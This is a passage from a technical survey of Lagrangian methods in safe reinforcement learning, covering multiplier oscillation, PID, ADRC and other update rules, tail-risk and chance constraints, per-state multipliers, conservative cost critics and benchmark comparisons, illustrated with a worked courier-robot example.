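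Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, make a similar criticism of theorems that guarantee convergence only in the limit. Under such theorems, convergence can be arbitrarily slow and the overshoot arbitrarily large. An engineer who has to stop training and install the last policy can't tell from either kind of theorem how safe that policy is.

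### Keeping the price running after training

One response is to accept the oscillation and let it continue in the deployed agent. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* includes the multipliers in the state that the policy observes. During training, it samples states and multipliers together and teaches the policy the best behaviour for every multiplier value, without updating the multipliers. Once the agent is in use, the multipliers start at 0 and follow the usual update, using the costs that the agent incurs. The agent changes its behaviour as soon as the multipliers change, because it has nothing left to relearn.

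The courier's trace shows this method in operation. The courier has already learned the best route for every value of the multiplier, and the current value determines which route it takes. The multiplier records how far the agent has fallen behind in meeting its constraints.

The accompanying theorem assumes that some policy stays strictly within the limits, that rewards and costs are bounded, and that each batch gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average. Under these conditions, the agent's long-run averages meet the limits with probability one. Its expected reward is within ηB²/2 of the best, where B is the largest possible gap between a single step's signal and its limit. For the courier, B is 0.75, so with η = 2 the guaranteed bound on the loss is 0.56 per trip, although the actual loss is zero.

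This solves the problem for tasks such as patrolling or sharing network capacity, where only the long-run average matters. It is an odd choice for a robot that might hurt somebody, because the multiplier falls after a period of low cost and the robot then returns to the dangerous route. The agent must also be able to measure its own costs while in use. A delivery robot, for example, can time its trips but may not notice that it has scratched a car.

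### Making the last policy converge

The courier swings because its best response jumps from one extreme to the other at λ = 6. Several methods smooth out that jump by paying the agent a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. If the bonus has weight τ, the courier's best response is to take the short route with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 6)/τ)).

With τ = 1, only λ ≈ 7.1 gives p = 0.25. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 2, the multiplier rises towards 7.1 without overshooting, and by the tenth trip the probability of the short route has fallen to 27%. The last policy is close to the right one, so the engineers can keep it. A smaller bonus distorts the original problem less but makes the policy respond more sharply to changes in λ. With τ = 0.1, the courier oscillates between routes again unless η is below about 1.07.

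Ding and colleagues combine an entropy bonus with a term that pulls λ towards zero, and update the policy and λ at the same rate. They prove that the last policy converges to an optimal one as the error target shrinks. However, λ stops changing once the policy exceeds the limit by τλ, where τ sets the strength of the pull. With τ = 0.01, the courier would settle about 0.06 over the limit and take the short route on roughly 31% of its trips. If training uses a slightly stricter limit, with a suitable margin, the last policy doesn't violate the real limit at all. Their other method replaces these terms with optimistic gradients, which extrapolate from recent changes to anticipate the next one. Its error shrinks by a constant factor at each step, but that factor depends on the problem and can be very close to 1.

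The proven convergence rates are slow. By Lu and colleagues' count, the regularised method of Ding and colleagues needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ policy-gradient evaluations to reach an error of ε, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many evaluations. Lu and colleagues reduce the exponent to 3.5, which lowers that factor to about 11, provided that training begins with a policy already close to the best for the initial multiplier. They also drop the assumption that the agent might start an episode in any state, which most earlier proofs needed and few real tasks satisfy. On a problem with two actions, much like the courier's, an older primal-dual method kept oscillating while theirs settled on the right policy.

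These proofs cover policies stored as lookup tables and log-linear policies with fixed features. PPO-Lagrangian with a neural network has no comparable guarantee. The practical lesson is probably just that an entropy bonus and a safety margin on the limit both help.

### Violations that cancel out

Theorems that cover all of training have a similar weakness. They bound the total violation and the regret, which is the total shortfall in return over all training episodes. A sublinear bound grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average per episode goes to zero. The guarantee on violation depends on whether an episode below the limit can make up for one above it.

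In its first 1,000 trips, the courier takes the short route 253 times and the long route 747 times. With cancellation, the long trips offset nearly all the overspend from the short ones, leaving a total of only 3. Without cancellation, the total is about 190 and keeps growing by 0.75 every four trips indefinitely.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that all earlier regret bounds for primal-dual algorithms relied on such cancellation. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that linear programming methods did not rely on it, but that the oscillation of Lagrangian methods kept their individual policies from coming close to the limit. The 2024 paper gave the first primal-dual algorithm with sublinear regret when only overspending counts. The algorithm learns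 a model of the environment as it goes and uses regularisation to make the last policy converge. Such a bound still permits violations during learning, but unlike the courier's, they must become rarer or smaller.

Research on such bounds has since returned to augmented states. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adds a running record of the constraint to the state and changes the reward by a bounded amount as that record changes. An earlier design by Sootla and colleagues made the reward minus infinity once the safety budget ran out. Keeping the change bounded allows a proof of bounds on both regret and violation.

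### PID updates

Most practical work keeps the basic loop and changes only the rule for the price. In 2020 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel borrowed the PID controller, standard in industry for everything from ovens to cruise control. As Spoor and colleagues write it, the update is

λ = max(0, K_P ξ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here ξ = J_C − d is the current excess cost. I is the sum of past excess costs, which the rule keeps at or above zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost has fallen. Engineers choose the three coefficients.

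The integral term K_I I is the ordinary Lagrangian update, with K_I in the role of η. It maintains the penalty that the policy needs even when the cost is exactly at the limit. The proportional term K_P ξ responds to the current excess over the limit and disappears as soon as the cost is back at the limit, so it raises the multiplier early without leaving it too high afterwards. The derivative term responds to the trend. If the cost climbs from 10 to 20 under a limit of 25, this term raises the multiplier even though the agent hasn't yet exceeded the limit.

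A PID rule helps little when the courier jumps between extremes. With K_I = 2 and K_P = 2, the courier takes its first long trip one trip sooner, but it still ends in a cycle with one short trip in four. No rule for the price alone can produce the right mixture from an agent that uses only the two extreme policies. A PID rule can help only if the policy changes gradually, as a neural network's does, and passes through intermediate behaviour that damping can act on.

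### How sensitive the multiplier is

The most detailed measurements of multiplier behaviour come from Spoor and colleagues. They trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and plotted the policies' final return and cost, which they call a λ-profile. With ten seeds for each multiplier, one profile takes 250 training runs of 35 million steps each. The first version of the study, from October 2025, covered only the four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, on which PPO-Lagrangian matched or beat the best fixed multiplier.

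A revision in March 2026 added four tasks in which simulated robots run under a speed limit, and a second cost limit for every task. The multiplier at which the cost meets the limit varies widely:

| Task | Best fixed λ at a limit of 25 | Best fixed λ at the other limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 0.80 | 1.07 (limit 10) |
| Goal1 | 2.31 | 4.67 (limit 10) |
| Button1 | 4.33 | 7.95 (limit 10) |
| Push1 | 0.73 | 2.24 (limit 10) |
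| Hopper | 1.11 | 0.07 (limit 400) |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 0.53 (limit 400) |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | 0.79 (limit 400) |
| Ant | 1.28 | 0.61 (limit 400) |

The earlier finding about learned multipliers did not hold across the larger set of tasks. On HalfCheetah with a cost limit of 400, the fixed multiplier gave an average return of 4,089 at a cost of 284, while the two adaptive versions averaged 2,940 and 3,366, also within the limit. On Ant with a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier's average return was −2,602, while both adaptive versions averaged more than 3,300. No method was best on every task, and on Goal1 with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit on average.

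Results also differ a great deal between seeds. The fixed multiplier's return on Ant had a standard deviation of 6,697. On Circle1, training with the multiplier that the profile picked out for a limit of 25 produced an average cost of 4.75. Because results vary between seeds, a method that meets the limit on average can still produce single runs that exceed it, and Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training with a margin below the required limit. Ding and colleagues arrived at the same margin from theory.

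Part of the sensitivity arises because λ is measured in units of reward, so multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the right λ by ten. Suppose the task and its danger stayed the same, but the rewards for the courier's routes were 100 and 40 instead of 10 and 4. The critical λ would be 60, and with η = 2 the courier would make 41 short trips before its first long one, instead of five. Spoor and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 gives the two equal weight. Even with this correction, the multipliers in the table range from 0.07 to 7.95.

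The comparison of update rules is less conclusive. The 2025 version measured how often the agent's cost exceeded the limit after first coming down to it. With the gradient update, the cost was over the limit for 44.7% of the remaining steps on Circle1, 24.4% on Button1 and 20.8% on Push1. With a PI controller (PID without the derivative term), it was over for 17.3%, 26.6% and 2.2%, but on Goal1 the cost never came down to the limit. The revision no longer includes these figures.

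Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control moves the stability problem into the choice of coefficients. That seems right, but they tested only one setting, which in the revision is K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0. At that setting, a constraint violation of 15 per episode adds 0.0015 to the integral part of the multiplier at each update, or only about 2.6 if it persists for all 1,750 updates in a run. Testing a controller this slow can't show how a well-tuned one would perform.

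### Newer update rules

Zhang and colleagues use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which industrial engineers developed as a more robust alternative to PID. Their first change is to replace the fixed cost limit with a moving target. At the start of training the cost is usually far above the limit, and trying to close the whole gap at once causes overshoot. ADRC therefore starts with a target equal to the current cost and lowers it smoothly to the limit. If the cost begins at 100, the limit is 25 and the tightening rate is 0.1 per update, the target is about 80 after ten updates and 28 after fifty.

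The other change is an observer, a running estimate of everything other than the multiplier that moves the cost, such as noise and the policy's learning. The multiplier compensates for that estimate. Written out, the rule is a PID controller on the gap between the cost and the moving target, plus a correction for the target's acceleration. The main novelty is therefore the target and how the rule sets its coefficients, partly from the recent behaviour of the cost.

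Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the running total altogether. For a fixed policy with average cost c, the exact best price is all or nothing: 0 if c is below the limit, and the largest allowed value if c is above it. Their method, SDLA, adds curved terms to the Lagrangian so that the best price changes smoothly. Between its lower and upper bounds, the price satisfies

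λ = β(c + m − d),

where β sets the strength of the response and m is a weighted average of the batch's episode costs, in which episodes with a high return after the penalty count for more. The method solves this equation afresh for every batch. If all episodes cost the same, m equals c, and the price becomes positive once the cost passes half the limit. With d = 25 and β = 0.1, a uniform cost of 12 gives a price of 0, a cost of 20 gives 1.5 and a cost of 25 gives 2.5. The agent feels the pressure well before it reaches the limit.

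Both groups report how much of training the policy spent above the cost limit, averaged over five seeds in the PPO rows:

| Source | Task and base algorithm | Ordinary update | PID | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | CarPush, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| Zhang and colleagues | RacecarGoal, PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| Zhang and colleagues | RacecarGoal, TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |
| Yu and colleagues | Ant, PPO | 39% | not given | 7% |
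| Yu and colleagues | Walker2d, PPO | 42% | not given | 13% |

The two new rules can't be ranked because they were tested on different tasks. ADRC's gains are large with PPO but nearly vanish on RacecarGoal with TD3, an off-policy algorithm. Even in its better results in these PPO tests, the agent is above the limit for at least two fifths of training. In a separate PPO test on RacecarGoal, Zhang and colleagues removed the moving target, and the share of training spent above the limit rose from 33% to 65%, so the gentler start that the moving target provides accounts for much of the benefit.

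Zhang and colleagues describe ADRC as robust to its settings because every value they tried beat the ordinary and PID updates. But the settings still matter a lot, since changing one control coefficient from 0.01 to 1 raised the share of training spent above the limit from 20% to 70%.

SDLA's lower violation rates came with almost no loss of return on Ant, where it earned 3,200 against PPO-Lagrangian's 3,206, and on Walker2d it earned slightly more. Its multiplier moved about ten times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian's, so safe training evidently does not require a smooth multiplier, provided that the multiplier moves at the right time. To test whether the early penalty alone explained the improvement, Yu and colleagues compared SDLA with a simpler rule whose penalty also starts at half the limit but does not adapt to the current cost. That rule violated the constraint 25% of the time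 on Ant and 74% on Swimmer, compared with 7% and 27% for SDLA.

On HASARD, a set of tasks in which the agent sees the world through a first-person camera, SDLA was the only method tested that met the average cost limit in all 18 combinations of task and difficulty. PID control usually ended very close to the limit, sometimes just above it, whereas SDLA often finished far below. In the easiest version of the Armament Burden task, SDLA had a cost of 12.8 under a limit of 50 and still earned more than twice the return of the PID version. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the baseline results came from archived runs.

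Without a running total, nothing makes SDLA's cost settle at the limit. Yu and colleagues prove that it reaches the best policy if β equals the optimal multiplier divided by m, but calculating that value requires knowing the optimal multiplier. For the courier, β would have to be 24. At the default of 0.1, the multiplier could never rise above 0.175, and the courier would always take the short route. The choice of β hardly mattered on Ant, since every value from 0.1 upwards kept the final cost below the limit with similar returns, but it could matter much more in a task with small costs and large rewards.

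Noisy cost estimates need a different remedy, because an ordinary update adds the error from an unlucky batch to the multiplier's running total. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, use two multipliers. They store one, u, and apply the other, λ = max(0, u + ρξ), to the policy, where ξ is the amount by which the current cost exceeds its limit and ρ is a scaling factor. After each batch, u moves only a fraction of the way towards λ. With u = 2, ρ = 0.1 and ξ = 15, the applied multiplier is 3.5 immediately, but if the fraction is 0.2, u rises only to 2.3. When the cost falls far enough below its limit, λ drops to zero and u shrinks, so an old violation doesn't keep the multiplier high indefinitely.

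Liu and colleagues prove convergence for convex problems with linear constraints, and their experiments cover energy reserves, pricing and inventory, and fair ranking. They have not tested the method on a reinforcement learning task, where changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits.

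## What a limit on average cost leaves out

A policy can meet its cost limit exactly, with a multiplier that has stopped changing, and still be dangerous. Suppose the limit is an average cost of 0.25 per trip, and three robot couriers each average exactly that. The first scrapes a gatepost lightly on every trip, at a cost of 0.25. The second takes the short route from the earlier example on a quarter of its trips, at a cost of 1 each time. The third incurs no cost on 99 of every 100 trips and has a disaster with a cost of 25 on the other.

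| Courier | Average cost | Trips with a cost of 1 or more | Average of the worst 10% of trips | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light scrape every time | 0.25 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Short route on one trip in four | 0.25 | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Disaster on one trip in a hundred | 0.25 | 1% | 2.5 | 25 |

Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that the multiplier update is the same for policies with the same average cost, no matter how bad their worst episodes are.

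An agent can keep its average cost within a limit while exceeding that limit in most episodes. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, describe an agent with two steps per episode. At each step it can move, which earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1, or stay put, with no reward or cost. The limit on average cost per episode is 1.95. If the agent moves with probability 0.9 at each step, its average cost is 1.8, but 81% of its episodes have a total cost of 2. The highest-return policy that meets the average limit exceeds 1.95 even more often, because an average of 1.95 requires a cost of 2 in at least 95% of episodes.

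### Limiting the worst episodes

The usual repair is to limit conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. The last two columns of the table give it for α = 0.1 and α = 0.01. If C is the total cost of an episode, then

CVaR_α(C) = minimum over ν of ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / α.

The best ν separates the worst fraction α of episodes from the rest, and the second term measures how far the costs of those worst episodes exceed ν. For the disaster-prone courier with α = 0.1, the best ν is 0 and the formula gives 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. The designer has to choose α carefully, because at 0.1 the worst tenth of trips includes nine clean trips for every disaster, which lowers the average.

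Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, put this limit into a Lagrangian by replacing J_C with the expression above and learning ν along with the policy and λ. The policy also has to observe the cost accumulated so far, because further cost affects the constraint only if the episode's total ends above ν. The method is still Lagrangian, but it solves a different problem with a larger state, and its guarantees are weaker, since Chow and colleagues prove convergence only to a locally optimal policy. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, object that such work has not shown how the relaxed problem relates to the original one.

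Lee and colleagues recover the duality result, under extra conditions, by applying CVaR to single steps instead of whole episodes. This defeats the purpose for the courier's owner, because the measure no longer reflects how unsafe steps are grouped into trips. If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, twenty-five unsafe steps in one trip and one in each of twenty-five trips produce the same distribution of step costs, apart from discounting.

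Deep learning versions usually estimate CVaR with a critic. WCSAC, which builds on SAC, learns the mean and variance of future cost and assumes that the cost follows a bell curve. At α = 0.1, its estimate of CVaR is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. This assumption works badly for rare disasters. The disaster-prone courier's cost has a standard deviation of about 2.5, so the bell curve overestimates CVaR at α = 0.1 (4.6, when the true value is 2.5) and underestimates it at α = 0.01 (6.9, when the true value is 25). Newer methods such as *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) have the critic predict quantiles of the cost instead, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

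*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that methods with a CVaR limit and a critic of this general kind had fewer violations than methods with a limit on expected cost. Tetteh and Fleming had more mixed results. They trained agents on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, ran each final policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten most costly. In four of the tasks, a simulated robot ran under a speed limit. Their tail-aware method kept the ten-episode average within 25 in every run on three of these tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. On HalfCheetah it had a return of 2,868 and no cost, while SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 3,255 and an average cost of 308.

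The tail-aware critic does not seem to have been essential. A variant that penalised average cost was also safe on both tasks tested. In single runs, so was SAC-Lagrangian when its training limit was lowered to 10 or 5. Ding and colleagues recommended this kind of safety margin for other reasons, and it is much simpler than a new critic. With the margin, the return on HalfCheetah fell sharply, to 1,693, but the return on Hopper was 1,000, slightly more than the tail-aware method's 877.

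None of the methods controlled the worst episodes in the navigation tasks with many hazards. On PointPush1, the tail-aware method had an average cost of 20, within the limit, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. On PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming tried tail-based multipliers, quantile critics and two methods that add safety information in other ways. As the penalties grew, the return approached zero, but the worst tenth still averaged more than about 130. They suggest that an agent can control the tail only if episodes that are both safe and rewarding are common enough. On PointButton1, such episodes made up at most 7% of the total. Short training may also have contributed. Tetteh and Fleming trained for a million steps, compared with 35 million in the study by Spoor and colleagues, and most of the standard methods they tested had not met even the average limit.

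CVaR also wastes data, a problem that *Return Capping* (2025) describes for agents that maximise their worst returns. Only the worst fraction α of episodes contributes to the policy gradient, so with 20 episodes per batch and α = 0.1, each update uses only two. If the episodes in the tail are all equally bad, the gradient vanishes. Under a CVaR cost limit, the reward part of the gradient still uses every episode, but the cost part has the same problems.

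### Chance limits and budgets that run out

A chance constraint limits how often something goes wrong, for example by requiring that at most 5% of trips have a cost of 1 or more. It ignores how bad those trips are, so the disaster-prone courier would pass and the one that takes the short route on a quarter of its trips would fail. A chance constraint is most useful when there is one definite kind of failure, such as a collision.

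Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, require the agent to stay in a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Limiting the agent to an average of δ unsafe steps per episode guarantees this, because at most a fraction δ of episodes can then contain any. But this limit can be much stricter than the requirement. If a robot that slides into a hazard takes 25 steps to get out, and δ = 0.01, the average limit allows this once in 2,500 episodes, while the original requirement allows it once in 100. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) instead starts with a looser average limit that every safe policy meets. Some unsafe policies meet it too, so the method then tightens it by a margin.

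Imposing the chance constraint directly avoids this waste, and the constraint still fits in a Lagrangian. Chen and colleagues derive the gradient this requires and show that the duality gap, which is zero for an average limit, is now at most about δ times the best multiplier for the strict average version. An agent that can remember whether it has already failed can avoid the gap, because counting only the first failure turns the chance constraint back into an average limit.

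Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, go further and require every episode to stay within its budget. They add the remaining budget to the state that the policy observes. This starts at the full budget, d, and shrinks with each cost. Once it is negative, the agent receives a penalty at every step in place of its reward. The method has no Lagrange multiplier, and the result is an ordinary Markov decision process that any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on. If the penalty were infinite, an optimal policy with a finite score would stay within budget with probability one, but in practice the penalty has to be finite. On a double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but there were a few more at 10,000 and 100,000, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

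A policy that observes its remaining budget can take risks early and become careful when little is left. Without this information, the double-pendulum agent left much of its budget unused and performed its task much worse. Sootla and colleagues also used this design to train a single policy for all budgets from 5 to 100. However, the design enlarges the state, does not protect the agent during training, and imposes a requirement that may be too strict for the task.

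*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how much return an agent can lose when every trip must meet the limit. Two routes each have a return of 8 and a cost of 5, a third has a return of 3 and a cost of 3, and the limit is 4. If only the average cost must meet the limit, the agent can split its trips evenly between the third route and one of the others, for an average return of 5.5. If every trip must meet it, the agent can take only the third route, and the return is 3. As a compromise, Jiang and colleagues track the cost in the state but subtract a finite penalty, only from episodes that exceed the limit. They prove that a large enough penalty always produces a policy that meets the average limit.

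### One price for every state

A single multiplier gives cost the same weight everywhere, so the agent incurs cost wherever it gains the most return. Suppose half of a courier's trips start at a warehouse, where the safe route is nearly as fast as the dangerous one, and half start at a school, where it is much slower. Under an average limit of 0.25, the best policy may have no cost on warehouse trips and 0.5 on school trips. The optimisation has worked correctly, but the safe warehouse trips offset school trips whose cost is twice the limit. A limit averaged over all of a language model's prompts has the same weakness.

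In Sootla and colleagues' experiments on the double pendulum, whose motion is deterministic, the Lagrangian agent learned to favour reward from some starting positions and safety from others, and met the limit on average.

Negative costs can also cancel positive ones within an episode. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a controller keeps the total within the limit while breaking the limit at an individual step. One of the paper's remedies is to count only the positive part of the cost, so that a total of zero means no step was unsafe. With a limit of zero, however, the total can never fall below the limit, so the ordinary update can raise the Lagrange multiplier but never lower it.

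*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) introduced a price for each state. A neural network takes the state s and outputs λ(s), and the Lagrangian becomes

J_R(π) − average over s of λ(s)(V_C(s) − d),

where V_C(s) is the expected future cost from s. This keeps the Lagrangian form but changes the problem, because there is now a limit for every state. The courier could then have a high price at the school and a low one at the warehouse.

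A network of prices is harder to train than a single number. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it makes the usual oscillation worse. Raising the price near a hazard also raises it in safe places nearby, and when the policy starts visiting different states, the network can lose the correct prices for the old ones. Their method, ALaM, adds a penalty on the square of the excess cost, so that the effective price in state s becomes

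max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

where F(s) is the excess and ρ is a weight. Like the applied multiplier of Liu and colleagues, this price responds to an overspend immediately. ALaM then trains the network to predict this effective price, as in ordinary supervised learning. The older method instead adjusted the network's parameters in whatever direction increased the penalty on current violations. ALaM also raises ρ by 1% whenever the overall violation is too large, up to a maximum of 5.

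The experiments covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. On a scale normalised for each task, ALaM combined high return and low cost better than all seven baselines. SAC-Lagrangian with one multiplier and the older multiplier network both oscillated heavily. PID control and a single multiplier with a squared penalty were steadier, but often reduced return. Restoring the older network update while keeping the squared penalty brought back much of the oscillation. The learned multipliers also made physical sense. As the robot's speed increased, the multiplier rose in the area around an obstacle, where a faster robot needs more room to brake.

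These results are good evidence that ALaM makes multiplier networks trainable, but weaker evidence of safety in every state, because the main comparison uses the average cost per episode. The limit for each state also applies only to expected cost, so the tolerance of 0.1 used in the experiments would allow a one-in-ten chance of an immediate unsafe step. The convergence proof assumes that the return is a concave function of the policy, which is false for the robot that must pass a pillar on one side or the other.

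### When the cost estimate is wrong

All these methods have to estimate the cost from experience, which is hard when harm is rare. If the disaster-prone courier's trips were grouped into batches of 20, 82% of the batches would have no disaster, and λ would fall after each of those. A batch with one disaster would have an average cost of 1.25, five times the limit. The engineers would need about 10,000 trips to estimate the disaster rate with a standard error equal to a tenth of the rate.

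More data or a smoother multiplier reduces noise, but off-policy methods also systematically underestimate cost. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the policy learns to choose actions with a low estimated cost, which are often the ones whose cost the critic has underestimated. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 1, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. The lower of the two estimates is 0.5 three times out of four and 1.5 otherwise, so it averages 0.75. The critic then uses such estimates as targets for earlier states, and the error accumulates.

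This kind of error matters more for cost than for reward. A policy can improve as long as the reward critic ranks the actions correctly, even if every value is too high, but the multiplier depends on whether the cost is above or below a fixed limit. If the true cost is 24, the limit is 25 and the estimate is 26, the multiplier rises when it should fall. Roy and colleagues' version of SAC-Lagrangian avoids this mistake by updating the multiplier from recent experience, but its policy still learns from the critic.

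In tests by Wu and colleagues, SAC-Lagrangian badly underestimated its cost and exceeded the limit. They correct for this with a conservative critic, which consists of several cost networks trained from different starting weights. Its estimate is the mean of the networks' estimates plus k standard deviations. If three networks estimate 20, 22 and 24, then with k = 2 the agent uses a cost of about 25.3 and behaves as if it were over a limit of 25. Only the cost estimate in the Lagrangian changes. However, the agent also rejects some policies that do meet the limit, possibly including the best one.

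Wu and colleagues add a squared penalty similar to ALaM's to recover some of the lost return. The penalty keeps the policy close to one good solution, so data accumulates there, the networks' estimates differ less, and the margin shrinks. On two example tasks, the combined method with k = 0.5 had far fewer violations during training than the conservative critic alone, even when the latter used a much larger k. *BCPPO* (2026) instead uses disagreement between critics as an extra penalty on the policy, while a PID rule controls the average cost.

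Networks trained on the same data can all predict a cost near zero if that data contains no disasters, so their agreement does not guarantee that they are right. On PointButton2, where unsafe events are sparse, Wu and colleagues found that even the conservative estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training.

### Limits that no policy can meet

Suppose roadworks raise the cost of the courier's long route from 0 to 0.3, while the limit stays at 0.25. Every policy now exceeds the limit by at least 0.05, so with η = 2 the multiplier λ rises by at least 0.1 per trip indefinitely. Once λ is above about 8.6, the courier takes the long route every time, so further increases don't make it safer, but they reduce the reward's influence relative to cost. At λ = 1,000, a difference of 6 in return counts as much as a difference of 0.006 in cost, so small errors in the cost estimate can outweigh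 the reward.

A limit that the agent cannot meet at first can cause similar problems. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), the constraint is a minimum level of task success, which an untrained agent cannot reach. The multiplier grows while the agent learns the task, and a large or suddenly changing multiplier can make actor-critic training unstable.

The simplest repair is to cap the multiplier. With a maximum of λ_max, the agent in effect maximises

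J_R(π) − λ_max × max(0, J_C(π) − d).

This still looks like a Lagrangian, but it replaces the limit with a fixed penalty for exceeding it, and the designer has to choose the size of that penalty in advance. Bounded multipliers do not guarantee useful behaviour either. When Roy and colleagues imposed all their requirements at once, the agent met them but failed completely at its main task. It had settled into a trivial behaviour that it could hardly leave without breaking a requirement. They solved this by making success at the task another constraint, with its own multiplier.

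Another repair is to loosen the limit itself with a slack term. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) describes this method, called resilient constrained learning, for a problem outside reinforcement learning. Applied to the courier, it would replace the limit d with d + u and subtract βu²/2 from the objective. The best choice of u is λ/β, so the slack works like the pull towards zero that Ding and colleagues put on λ, and λ stops rising once the average cost exceeds d by λ/β. With β = 200 and roadworks on the route, λ settles at 10 and the courier always takes the long route. The method keeps the Lagrangian form but solves a looser problem, even when the original limit is feasible.

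Even with a separate multiplier for each state, a task that is feasible as a whole can contain states from which no policy can meet the limit, such as when a car is already moving too fast to stop. *Feasible Actor-Critic* notes that the multiplier goes to infinity for infeasible starting states. No multiplier can make such a state safe, so the agent has to avoid entering it. A backup policy and its switching rule are meant to ensure this at every step.

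## What Lagrangian methods are measured against

Most of what researchers know about Lagrangian methods comes from training several algorithms on simulated robots and comparing the results. Comparison with an agent trained for reward alone shows how much return the cost limit takes away, and comparison with an agent trained with a fixed penalty shows what adjusting λ during training adds. Other baselines, such as Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), handle the limit without a slowly learned multiplier, so comparing against them shows whether the multiplier's benefits outweigh its oscillations.

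### The standard tasks and measures

Safety Gym has three robots. Point drives forward and turns, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. The arena layout changes between episodes, and some tasks have moving objects as well as hazard zones and vases. Safety-Gymnasium adds more robots and the speed-limit tasks, in which every step above a set speed incurs a cost. For Ant, that speed is 2.62 metres per second.

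The usual limit is a cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode, which lets a robot spend 2.5% of its time in danger. Ray and colleagues compare algorithms by the final policy's average return, its average cost, and the cost rate, which can be the same for a run whose cost swings widely and one whose cost is steady. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such runs by measuring the average excess over the limit as a fraction of the limit. This is 0.5 for a run that spends half of training at a cost of 50 per episode and the other half at 0, and 0 for a run that stays at 25 throughout.

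### Training without a limit, or with a fixed penalty

CRAX is a benchmark in the style of Safety-Gymnasium that runs on GPUs. Tomilin and colleagues used it to train ordinary PPO and seven safe methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25, ten random seeds and 500 million steps per run. On the easiest version of Point Goal, ordinary PPO had a return of 36.6 at a cost of 100.4, and PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9, so the limit reduced the return by about 6%. On Humanoid Velocity, a speed-limit task, it reduced the return by more than half, from 5,376 to 2,443, and the cost from 1,153 to 12.

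Unconstrained training also shows when a limit is too loose to matter. On the easiest versions of two other tasks, ordinary PPO finished with costs of 15.0 and 20.2 without any incentive to keep costs low. Differences between safe methods on those tasks reflect how well they learn to earn reward and are weak evidence of how well they handle a limit.

Unconstrained PPO is a poor baseline when it has not learned the task well. On the second level of Point Goal, its return was 30.0, while the constrained method FOCOPS reached 73.3 within the limit. A limit can't raise the best achievable return, so PPO's return must have been far below that of the best unconstrained policy.

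For the fixed penalty, Tomilin and colleagues subtracted one unit of reward per unit of cost on every task. This penalty was too large on the easiest Point Goal, where the agent's cost was only 10.2 out of a budget of 25, and far too small on the easiest Point Push, where its cost was 150.8. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) found a narrower gap between too small and too large a penalty when they trained a simulated ant to run in a wide circle without leaving a safe area. The ant incurred massive costs at a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward at a penalty of 5.

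These comparisons show that an adaptive multiplier saves the designer from searching for a penalty, but not that it leads to a better policy than the penalty such a search would find. Spoor and colleagues tested directly whether it does, with mixed results.

### How CPO takes a step

Achiam and colleagues designed CPO to keep every policy during training, not just the final one, within the cost limit or close to it. CPO extends TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), the predecessor of PPO. At each update, TRPO looks for the largest improvement in reward within a trust region, the set of policies similar enough to the current one. Similarity is measured by the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states the current policy visits. CPO adds the cost limit as a second constraint on each update.

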